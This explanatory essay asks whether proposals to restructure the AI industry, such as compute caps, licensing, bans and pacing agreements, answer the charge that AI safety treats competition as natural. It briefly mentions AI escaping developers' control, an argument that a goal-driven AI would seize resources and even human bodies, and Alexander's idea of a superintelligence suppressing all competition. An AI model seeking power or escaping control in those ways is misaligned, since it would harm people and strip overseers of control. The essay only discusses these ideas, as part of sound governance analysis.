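# Do AI safety proposals to restructure the industry answer the charge that the field treats competition as natural?

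## What the dispute is about

AI safety is the work of preventing large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as an AI escaping its developers' control or helping somebody make a biological weapon. The field consists of the researchers, institutes, campaign groups and company staff who do this work. It is small, with about 1,100 people working full time at organisations devoted to AI safety in 2025. A little over half of them did technical research, and the rest worked on policy and advocacy. That count includes people at the companies that build the most advanced AI but leaves out many academics.

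Much of the writing on AI safety describes a race to build the most capable AI, both among companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and between the United States and China. Each competitor has a reason to hurry because the others might. Critics, including the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, argue that the field treats this race as a fact of nature, when people created it and could change it. Defenders answer that the field has proposed many ways to change it, including legal limits on computing power and agreements to slow down. Whether these proposals answer the criticism depends on which part of the competition the critics mean and how much of the field they are criticizing.

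### AGI and the companies at the frontier

The prize in the race is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning an AI that matches people at most mental work. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. OpenAI defined AGI slightly differently in its 2018 Charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The principles OpenAI published in 2026 put less weight on AGI, as heise reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

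People who use the term "AGI" disagree about whether it already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition, test or threshold. Two weeks later, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed a Google vice president who thinks language models have been general for years and a veteran AGI researcher who thinks today's systems still fall short.

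If Brockman is right, it is too late to propose leaving AGI unbuilt, and people can only propose stopping short of something stronger. So when a critic complains that the field takes AGI for granted, it helps to ask whether the critic means human-level systems or superintelligence.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. *California SB 53* (2025) defines one as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic). A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Legislators expected these definitions to become outdated as models improved, so they told a state agency to review them every year.

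### Why computing power is the usual point of control

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") to make an AI model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but compute requires chips, which are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why this makes compute a good means for governments to regulate AI. Large training runs are detectable because they take thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of electricity. Governments can prevent people from getting chips. Compute can be measured, so rules can set numerical thresholds. Finally, a handful of firms dominate several key steps in making the chips, so governments have few firms to monitor.

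Training is a better target for regulation than use. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model can take only a few. So once a dangerous model exists, a government has far more hardware to police.

Limits on compute may not work for long, though. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years at the low end of that range, and less than 3 × 10^22 at the high end. A legal limit would have to keep falling to have the same effect, and Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

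### How a race to the bottom on safety works

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the standard account. Suppose that several companies are building similar systems and that finishing first is more valuable than finishing second. If one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everybody else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut their testing too. Once they have all done so, their positions are roughly what they would have been if nobody had, but every product is more dangerous. Economists call this a collective action problem because each company does better by cutting its testing, given what it expects of the others, even though all of them would do better if none cut.

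OpenAI's safety rules contain a mild example of the pressure, because they make the company's precautions depend partly on those of other developers. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. With these conditions, the policy is far from a promise to match the worst firm in the industry.

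*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged in a simplified laboratory race were more inclined to pick the unsafe option. They were playing a game, though, and didn't face the legal and reputational risks that a company would.

In Askell and colleagues' account, a race to the bottom on safety requires an advantage for whoever comes first. They accept that AI may not offer one, since latecomers can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes. The race also requires weak rules. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The three think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers accept.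 Drug companies still try to beat one another, so cooperation on safety, in this sense, does not require an end to competition.

### What it means to naturalize something

To naturalize something is to treat it as a fact of nature even though people made it and could change it. The French critic Roland Barthes made the classic complaint about this in *Mythologies* (1957), where he wrote that he "resented seeing Nature and History repeatedly confused" in everyday accounts of the world.

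Rush hour is a simple case. Roads jam at half past eight because employers and schools have chosen similar starting times, but drivers treat the jam like rain and plan around it. Each driver is right to do so, since no driver can clear the road alone. A town council would be wrong to treat the jam the same way, because it could stagger school hours, charge for road use or run more buses.

A company can say that competition keeps it from slowing down alone without treating competition as natural. It may face pressure that it cannot remove by itself but that companies could remove together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies describe "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. The charge fits someone who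 concludes that nobody can change the situation because no single company can, or who never asks what all the companies, or a government, could do.

### Three things that a thinker can treat as fixed

"Competition" covers several things, and a writer can hold one of them constant while proposing to change another.

The most obvious cause of competition is that the rivals want to win. Companies want the leader's revenue and standing, and governments fear a hostile power with better AI. Askell and colleagues mostly take such motives as given, and often treat companies as if they were motivated only by profit. They add that they do not find this assumption plausible, and that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling". They were working out a worst case, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim about what companies are bound to do, which may be one source of the dispute.

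Market structure, meaning how many firms compete, who owns them, and under what rules, is a separate matter. The drug industry shows how different rules can lead equally competitive firms to behave differently. The number of firms can change too. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) considers a scenario in which competition drives AI forward faster than society can install guardrails, and concludes that a monopoly held by a responsible AGI developer would then be better than "breakneck competition". It also reports an argument from AI safety researchers that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. Someone who reasons like this does not think of the number of rivals as natural, although the scenario still has somebody building AGI.

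The proposals also differ in how they treat the goal of building AGI. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Turning two rivals into one would be a real change in structure, but the surviving project would still pursue AGI. Under Barnett's plan, governments would prohibit training runs above a certain size, so that they would decide whether to build more powerful AI. Yet Barnett takes rivalry between states largely as given: a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so the plan relies on international inspection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but much less easily outside the borders of a sovereign state.

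Because of these differences, the two sides can easily end up arguing about different things. A defender who produces a detailed licensing plan has an answer for critics who think the field takes market rules as given, but not for those who object to the goal of AGI.

### Five kinds of structural proposal

A structural proposal is a plan that would change market structure, or the pace of the whole industry, rather than one firm's conduct. Five kinds come up most often:

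- A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI model.
- A licence is official permission that a company must get before it trains or releases certain models, unlike the US review that Brockman cited for Astra, which was voluntary, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.
- A ban forbids everyone to build a certain kind of AI, either for good or until some condition holds.
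- A joint project is a shared programme that replaces rival efforts to build advanced AI.
- A pacing agreement commits developers or governments to slow the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it.

Many other ideas for easing the race fall outside this definition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that companies coordinate on safety research, which would leave the number of firms, their owners and their speed much as they are. Some ideas are borderline. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 specialists, suggested that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and use it to police each other and set minimum standards. This would not require a new law, but if the standards were enforced, the industry would be competing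 under new rules.

### Two readings of the charge

Taken strictly, the charge is that nobody in the AI safety field treats competition as changeable, so a single serious counterexample would refute it. To count as serious, a plan should come from someone in the field who wants people to adopt it, and it should be one that would alter the industry's structure or pace. Sastry and colleagues list compute caps, a change in the overall pace of AI progress and a joint "megaproject" among the things that control over compute could make possible. But they offer these as illustrations, and they report that they differ widely among themselves over which, if any, would be desirable. Their list shows that people in the field have thought about the options, but it is not an example of advocacy.

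On a looser reading, the charge is that the field *usually* reasons as if competition were fixed. The complaint that economists ignore housework can be read the same way. One good book would refute it if it meant that no economist had ever studied housework, but testing a claim about what most economists do requires going through the journals and textbooks. For AI safety, the equivalent evidence would be what most of the field's papers assume, what its funders pay for, how its staff spend their time and what its organisations ask of legislators. A dozen detailed plans for restructuring the industry would not settle the matter, because a field of more than a thousand people could produce them and still put most of its effort into making each company's models a little safer while the companies keep competing.

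The looser charge is harder both to refute and to prove. A researcher who spends ten years on the inner workings of neural networks may believe that the race cannot be changed, or that it should change but other people are better placed to change it. The published work could look the same either way.

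## The claim that AI safety treats competition as a fact of nature

In 2017 Elon Musk warned that AI might end civilization by accident. His example was a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization and covers the Earth in strawberry fields so that it can pick more. Most people find this absurd, and Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, asked why a surprising number of technologists do not.

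Chiang argues that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that people could just as well imagine a genie that solves all the world's problems, or a mathematician that proves theorems too abstract for anyone to follow. Technologists instead imagine something that pursues one goal without limit, grows exponentially and destroys its competitors. Chiang thinks this seems plausible to them because they already know tech companies, which behave this way.

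The imagined AI can outwit humanity, but it never steps back to ask whether its plan is a good idea. Chiang calls this missing ability "insight", the word psychologists use for a patient's awareness of being ill. He argues that corporations lack it too. The people in charge presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and trains them to accept whatever the market decides as good. Both the AI and corporations also lack outside control. The AI in these stories has no working off switch, and Chiang saw the internet of 2017 as almost entirely unregulated.

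There is a saying that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. Chiang concludes that Silicon Valley created "a devil in their own image" by imagining the end of the world as a form of capitalism.

Chiang's complaint is about naturalizing, though he doesn't use the word. In his account, some companies, under some rules, learned to put growth ahead of everything else, and their owners came to assume that any powerful intelligence would do the same. Chiang thinks they take a motive for granted, the will to win at any cost. He does not discuss a race to build AGI. Most of his targets are billionaires and technologists, not safety researchers. He mentions the researchers' work only briefly, remarking that designing a "friendly" AI is more fun to think about than regulating industry. That remark is about where people put their attention, so it belongs to the looser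 version of the charge.

### Alexander's answer to Chiang

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, thought the essay was a bad argument about AI. Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts that corporations and superintelligences have something in common. People at Facebook know that its users value friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge, and a superintelligence might likewise understand human values and ignore them. Alexander objects that this likeness doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, just as a fusion power plant's resemblance to a star doesn't show that fusion power is impossible.

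Alexander also doubts that technologists are projecting their own faults onto machines. He argues that anyone who looks for resemblances will find some, and that amateur therapists who explain away a patient's fear this way sometimes learn later that the fear was justified. He traces the worry about AI to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rather than to Silicon Valley's billionaires.

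This works as a defence of taking AI risk seriously. Chiang never addresses the standard reason for expecting a capable AI to seek power: more resources help with almost any goal. One commenter under Alexander's post applied this reasoning to Chiang's harmless mathematician, arguing that a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could still use the atoms in people's bodies to build itself a bigger brain.

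But other commenters pointed out that Chiang was writing mainly about capitalism, and Alexander hardly disputes him on that subject. He writes that "evolution optimizes relentlessly for reproductive fitness, capitalism optimizes relentlessly for money". The two may well have that in common, but legislatures wrote the laws that govern companies and can rewrite them, and no comparable body sets the rules of natural selection. Comparing the two without mentioning this difference is roughly what the critics complain of.

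### Moloch, the force that nobody controls

The comparison with evolution has a longer history. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes what he calls multipolar traps. These work like the race to the bottom on safety, except that what competitors sacrifice can be anything they value, and those who refuse may not survive. He uses the name Moloch for these traps, after the god of child sacrifice who is to blame for the misery of modern civilization in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

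Alexander finds the pattern in fourteen places, including sweatshops, arms races, cancer, scientific publishing and an island of rats whose artists die out because other rats spend all their time looking for food. The sweatshop owner might like to pay better wages but would lose business to a competitor who paid less. The pattern doesn't require anyone to be wicked, and one reader in a forum discussion of *Meditations on Moloch* concluded that much of what is wrong with the world "is the fault of no one".

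Alexander makes competition sound natural by comparing institutions to rivers, but he also says people can change the incentives that shape them. He argues that if you know the terrain, you can predict where the water will go, and if you know people's incentives, you can predict what institutions they will end up with. He adds that people can change incentives just as they can dig canals, although they only do so when they have an incentive to. He also credits governments with stopping fish farmers from polluting a shared lake and with preventing arms races within their own borders, by making rules and punishing people who break them.

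Alexander expects such successes to run out. Politicians also compete, for votes and donations, so they fall into traps of their own. A country that walls itself off still faces foreign companies and armies. Technology also weakens the other limits on competition. For example, employers now have to offer conditions that workers will accept, but they won't have to once robots can do the work. Alexander considers handing everything to a monarch, who would have no rivals at home, but objects that this would put the country at the mercy of one person and still leave it competing with its neighbours.

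So he looks for something with no rivals anywhere. A superintelligence that shared human values and got far enough ahead to suppress all competition would end the traps for good. Goedecke, a blogger who ranks the essay among this century's most influential writing for AI researchers, also concludes that competitors can escape such a trap for good only if a single power ends up in control. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to human survival, recommended the essay in *Moloch* and wrote that the institute might research the idea.

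Alexander's argument supports the critics much better than Musk's strawberry example does. He treats human politics as a temporary defence and expects superintelligence soon, writing that in the very near future "we are going to lift something to Heaven". On this view, competition among people is close to permanent, and building superintelligence is the cure. However, Alexander doesn't give enough support for his inference that governments will eventually fail because they face bad incentives. His own examples include governments that faced bad incentives and succeeded anyway.

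### How people get out of traps

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on the blog Nintil, goes through Alexander's examples one at a time and finds ways out of many of them. In one, everyone in a country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who objects. The reply argues that someone would admit to their family at dinner that the rule is mad, the family would agree not to enforce it, and the agreement would spread from one trusted friend to the next. Real people also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a reason to cooperate now so that others will cooperate later.

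Companies also find ways to escape competition. In early 2000, PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were fighting for the same market, and many PayPal employees were working 100-hour weeks. Both companies feared that a financial crash would ruin them before either could win, so they merged. The blogger admits that this story may be idealised, though the merger certainly happened.

These ways out apply only partly to AI. There are few frontier developers, they know each other well, and they deal with each other year after year, which makes cooperation easier. But people cooperate in a repeated game because they expect another round. If a company believes that whoever builds superintelligence first wins permanently, it has little reason to care about its reputation afterwards.

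*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* also directly answers the comparison with evolution: people, unlike evolution, can see a meteorite coming and act before it lands. The blogger also doubts that the sweatshop is a trap. The owners may not care very much about their workers, in which case low wages reflect what the owners want and better coordination among them would change nothing. That possibility is awkward for anyone who blames the AI race on Moloch, because a company that says competition forces it to hurry may also want to hurry.

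### Carrigan and Tegmark

The sociologist Mark Carrigan raised a similar worry about Max Tegmark in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...* (2023). Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Moloch was tricking humanity into a race towards its own destruction, and that people can see the trick but "we still have no choice but to fall for it".

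Carrigan found it odd that a rationalist as committed as Tegmark would explain competition between capitalist firms with Moloch, a figure from folklore, rather than with political economy or even ordinary economics. Sometimes Tegmark seemed to mean capitalist competition by "Moloch". At other times, Carrigan thought, he was explaining away people's destructive motives as the work of a mysterious force.

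The choice of words affects what people look for next. Somebody who describes the race as a contest between firms can ask who owns the firms, who lends them money and which laws they operate under, and each answer suggests something a government could change. Calling the race "Moloch" doesn't prompt these questions, though it doesn't rule them out.

However, Carrigan's complaint that Tegmark "simply refuses to talk about capitalism" is wrong as a description of the interview. According to the transcription in Daily Kos' *If you worry about Late Capitalism worry about AI*, Tegmark said that "the Moloch I talked about is exactly the capitalist Moloch". He then made a brief political-economic argument that people had built an economy that optimizes only for profit, and that companies had grown large enough to capture their regulators.

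Tegmark also did not act as if he thought the race was unstoppable. According to *The case for halting AI development*, a summary of the interview, he recorded it a few hours before his institute called for a six-month halt to training models more advanced than GPT-4. In the interview, he called a coordinated global pause the only chance to make the necessary changes. Fridman linked to the pause letter and Alexander's essay on the same page. Tegmark was asking all the companies to stop together, so by "no choice" he probably meant that a company acting alone had no choice.

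This answers only part of Carrigan's complaint. A pause slows companies for six months but doesn't change who owns them or what their investors expect. If the pursuit of profit causes the race, as Tegmark himself said, the companies would have the same reasons to race when the pause ended. A defender can reply that the pause was meant to allow time for other changes, but then the argument depends on what those changes were.

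### A writer who blames capitalism and fears extinction

*Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, is the kind of account Carrigan was missing. The article, a cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, criticizes the left for keeping quiet about the possibility that AI could kill everyone and has a section headed "Capitalism Makes It Worse".

Lovely's evidence comes from particular companies. Alarmed by competition from OpenAI's technology, Google declared a "code red" and changed how much risk it would accept. It released its chatbot Bard over the objections of staff, one of whom had called the chatbot "a pathological liar". OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind began as independent organisations with a mission, but by 2024 each had either become part of a technology giant or taken billions of dollars from one.

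OpenAI is the most telling case because its founders had tried to prevent the problem through the company's structure. A nonprofit board with a duty to "humanity" controlled the company. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and everyone else at OpenAI, and most employees threatened to accept unless the board reinstated him. The employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. Lovely says the board acted out of mistrust of Altman more than any immediate concern about safety. Even so, people with money at stake were able to overrule the board that was supposed to restrain them. "Moloch" would be a poor explanation here, since Microsoft and the employees had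 identifiable interests and identifiable ways of pursuing them.

Several of the safety researchers Lovely contacted were willing to discuss capitalism. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, the field's leading funder, wrote that a maximally efficient market economy would logically end up without humans, because humans are inefficient at making money. She also called the fear of extinction "a very anti-industry belief to have". Markus Anderljung of the think tank GovAI wrote that anyone worried about capitalism now should worry more about an economy run by AI systems trained to maximize profit. Many sources likened corporations to superintelligences to explain the danger from AI, though Chiang had used the same comparison to cast doubt on that danger.

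These answers refute the claim that nobody in AI safety thinks about capitalism, but they are weaker evidence of the field's habits. The researchers were answering a journalist from a socialist magazine, who presumably asked about the subject, and what people say when asked can differ from what they write unprompted. Lovely also knew their community, having volunteered in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that took up AI risk early.

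### Would socialist countries race too?

Some of Lovely's readers thought the article was wrong to blame capitalism. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, and it built nuclear and biological weapons anyway. It was no safer with dangerous technology than its rivals. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. In China today, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities. The philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely in an interview that socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build AGI.

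Lovely replied to readers that governments have more reason than firms to hesitate over AGI. A firm could greatly cut its labour costs and raise its profits, while a government might gain economic growth and military power but lose stability and popular support. Another reader argued that markets speed up AI because whoever owns the chips keeps the profit from them. Officials in a planned economy could order the same chips, but they would not personally get rich if the investment paid off.

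The Soviet example shows that abolishing capitalism in one country wouldn't end the race, but it doesn't show that rivalry is inevitable, because the Soviet Union was competing with a capitalist superpower throughout the Cold War. If Lovely's readers are right that markets mainly affect the speed of the race, that effect matters a good deal to anyone who wants more time for safety research.

Whether firms or states are more to blame for the race matters little to the charge that AI safety treats competition as natural. People also made the system of rival states, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties that limited their nuclear arsenals. A defender who says that socialists would race too shifts the blame from firms to states but doesn't show that the race is natural. To show that, the defender would have to argue that any group of rivals will race under any rules, and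 the Cold War treaties count against that claim.

### "Hard to change" and "cannot be changed"

A commenter on a forum popular with AI safety researchers gave a different defence. The commenter suspected that most people there already believe companies will build AGI because of capitalism, but don't dwell on it because "getting rid of capitalism isn't tractable", meaning that effort spent on it would achieve too little.

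If the commenter is right, many in the field do treat capitalism as a fixed background to their work, but they do so because of how difficult and unlikely they judge change to be. They could revise that judgment if the evidence changed, whereas someone who thinks competition *cannot* be changed has no reason to keep looking at the evidence.

The difference is large when the stakes are large. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks a campaign for new rules has a 2 percent chance of halving it. On average the campaign removes 0.1 percentage points of risk (2 percent of 5 points), twice as much as a technical project that is certain to remove 0.05 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why "it will probably fail" isn't a sufficient reason for people who fear extinction to ignore the rules of the industry. If the chance of success were zero, the campaign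 would be worth nothing however high the stakes.

Chiang also asked for less than the commenter supposes. He wanted companies "not to abandon capitalism completely, just to rethink the way they practice it", and he complained that Google, Facebook and Amazon were escaping antitrust scrutiny. Changes of that size are compatible with capitalism, as the drug industry shows. Even if capitalism is here to stay, that doesn't settle whether a government could license AI models, limit how much computing power developers use or break up a company.

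Chiang's own remedy is the hope that companies will come to recognize the consequences of their behaviour, but a company that did so alone might lose its customers to one that didn't. Alexander's traps explain well why insight is not enough and why the rules would have to bind every competitor. Companies can also fight such rules. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, Lovely blamed a pressure campaign by the tech industry in a piece for Jacobin.

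## Caps, licences and bans as evidence that competition can be changed

Companies sometimes lose such fights, and societies hold back valuable technologies more often than talk of an unstoppable race suggests. Grace (2022) made this argument to the AI safety field in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and began by conceding much of the critics' complaint. In her experience, people who feared that AI would kill everyone had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence. When that proved too hard, they still dismissed stopping anyone from building a dangerous one, because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace thought they were more ambitious about solving the technical problem than about coordinating people. She added that the field was large and that she saw only part of it.

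Grace's main evidence is a list of technologies that people developed slowly, or not at all, out of caution or for ethical reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although 500,000 people a year were dying of the infection. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on their own research, followed by guidelines that ruled out certain experiments. Countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, although it might make them more competitive, and as far as she knows they never explicitly agreed to hold back. Chinese authorities imprisoned someone who edited the genes of babies there.

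These cases refute the idea that people inevitably build any technology that would be valuable, but they are weaker evidence about races between rivals. The vaccine ban shows that an agency with the power to refuse permission can stop an industry for decades, though many people may have died as a result. It doesn't show rivals holding back voluntarily. Human gene editing is a closer example, but a country that edited its citizens' genes would wait a generation for any advantage, while an AI company can sell a better model as soon as it is ready. Grace also only guesses that the technologies on her list are valuable, and acknowledges that some of the weapons may not be useful.

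Grace suspects that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Unlike AI now, though, penicillin in the 1930s did not have hundreds of billions of dollars of investment behind it.

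According to *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, the view that slowing AI would be good became far more popular in the community after Grace's essay. Her criticism may therefore fit the field of 2022 better than today's. Several people in the field have since proposed limits and bans for governments to impose. These proposals can't prove that competition will change, but they show which parts of it, if any, their writers think can change.

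### Licences and the power to block a release

Under a licensing system, companies still compete but need permission first. Markus Anderljung, the GovAI researcher whom Lovely asked about capitalism, was the lead author of an early paper on licensing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites it as an example of the approach in which governments tightly regulate and license AI development.

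Anthropic was asking for less at the time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company feared legislators would guess wrong about the dangers and burden developers with useless requirements. It therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. By 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were plain. Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models threaten cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow. He wanted governments to regulate AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that this went far beyond anything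 Washington was seriously considering.

The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover any company that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would publish the results and hire an independent evaluator to review them.

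A government agency would then check whether the company had skipped a required report, picked an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little access. It would also check whether the evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards running. In any of these cases, the agency could seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could have a model already on the market restricted.

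Anthropic presents these powers as options and says that policymakers could begin with something lighter. It also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court for every remedy or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

The framework is looser than aviation regulation and closer to a veto than to a licence. A manufacturer can't deliver a new airliner to customers until the regulator has certified the design, but the framework never requires an AI company to wait for approval. The company publishes its test results when it releases the model, and the evaluator reviews a risk report that comes out at least every six months.

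Licensing restricts a company's right to put a dangerous product on the market and keep it there. It doesn't limit the number of firms, the size of their training runs or the capability of the models they may try to build, and it would delay them only for as long as testing takes. Still, it addresses the race to the bottom on safety. A company that cut its testing could lose the right to sell its next model, so cutting tests would no longer be an easy way to get ahead. Drug regulation works on the same principle.

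OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls Anthropic's plan "a sharply different answer" because of this difference. Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds weaken that charge somewhat, because they would exempt a start-up with modest revenue and spending. But a start-up that grew past them would have to meet requirements that Anthropic already had the staff to handle.

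Amodei deliberately preserves one race, between democracies and repressive governments. He wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries so that they can "contain and outcompete" those governments. He would welcome any country that met the coalition's standards, so he doesn't regard the division as permanent, but in the meantime he wants the democracies to win. He also writes that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material, and that governments may then need harsher rules than he proposes.

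Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, already wants harsher rules. When world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in September 2026, he asked every country to license AI companies before they develop a system and again before they release it (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). He also asked for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to work on AI that improves itself. Countries would close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. A large country could do this without waiting for a treaty, since foreign companies that wanted to sell there would have to obey its rules wherever they trained their models.

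### A cap on computing power

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, had already proposed a fuller scheme. Governments would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^27 operations or run one at more than 10^20 operations per second, to keep AI from becoming too powerful or thinking too fast. Developers would have to report any model trained with more than 10^25 operations or run at more than 10^18 operations per second.

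In March 2025, when Aguirre published these numbers, no trained system exceeded the training cap. The cap would limit only future systems, but the industry was approaching it quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year.

Below the cap, the rules would depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. A system weak in all three properties would need no permission. One strong in a single property might need approval for some uses. If a system is strong in two, its developer would have to register it before training and, before release, show a national authority, with independent audits, that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. If it is strong in all three, which is how Aguirre defines AGI, the authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training could start.

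Aguirre relies on these licences because he thinks a cap on computing power, unless it were quite low, would probably not prevent an AGI strong enough to disrupt society. He also wants strict liability for systems that are strong in all three properties, meaning that the developer pays for any harm they do, even if nobody can prove a mistake. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence. He hopes this liability will lead companies to build controllable tools instead of AGI until they can make AGI trustworthy.

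Enforcement would depend on the chips. Aguirre would require the few companies that make them to build in security features like those that let owners lock a stolen phone remotely. A large cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, so the governor could stop a training run partway through by withholding permission.

The United States would move first by asking every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses chips made there to stop any run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, registration and the hardware requirements would become compulsory. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The agency could raise the cap if researchers found a way to guarantee safety, or lower it as algorithms improved, which is Aguirre's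 answer to the erosion that Barnett describes.

The plan would leave as many firms in the market as before. They could keep racing up to a cap on computing power that applied to all of them, and would then compete on how well they used what they were allowed. Aguirre expects them to turn to smaller and more specialised systems.

He is more cautious about rival states. The United States would tell other countries that it might lift its pause if they refused to take similar steps. So under his scheme, one government can change the race between companies by law, but countries can end the race between them only by agreement.

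### One training run under different rules

Suppose an American company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. Under today's rules it can begin as soon as it has the chips and the money. California's law requires it to publish its safety procedures and report serious incidents, because the run is far above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Under a presidential order, the company may also give the federal government up to 30 days before release to test the model for cybersecurity risks. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes this arrangement as voluntary. A Senate bill would make government access compulsory, but the company still wouldn't need approval to release the model or have to fix what the testers found. State legislators have mostly failed to go further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviews state bills up to June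 2026, found that the strictest ones stalled while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The run is three times the cap in Aguirre's rules. Until countries agree to lift that cap, the company may not train the model or, if it trains it anyway, release it.

The company could shrink the run to 9 × 10^26 operations. That is under the cap but 90 times the reporting threshold, so the company must register the run. If the model is likely to be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training starts. Before release, the company must guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and show, among other things, that the model has an off switch nobody can remove. The company also faces strict liability. Aguirre exempts small models, but only below a threshold at least ten times lower than the cap, or 10^26 operations at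 most.

The company might try to get round the cap by training a large model with 8 × 10^26 operations, then using that model's output to train a second one with another 4 × 10^26. Each run is under the cap, but Aguirre counts the first model's training towards the second's total. That total comes to 1.2 × 10^27, so the second model would be illegal.

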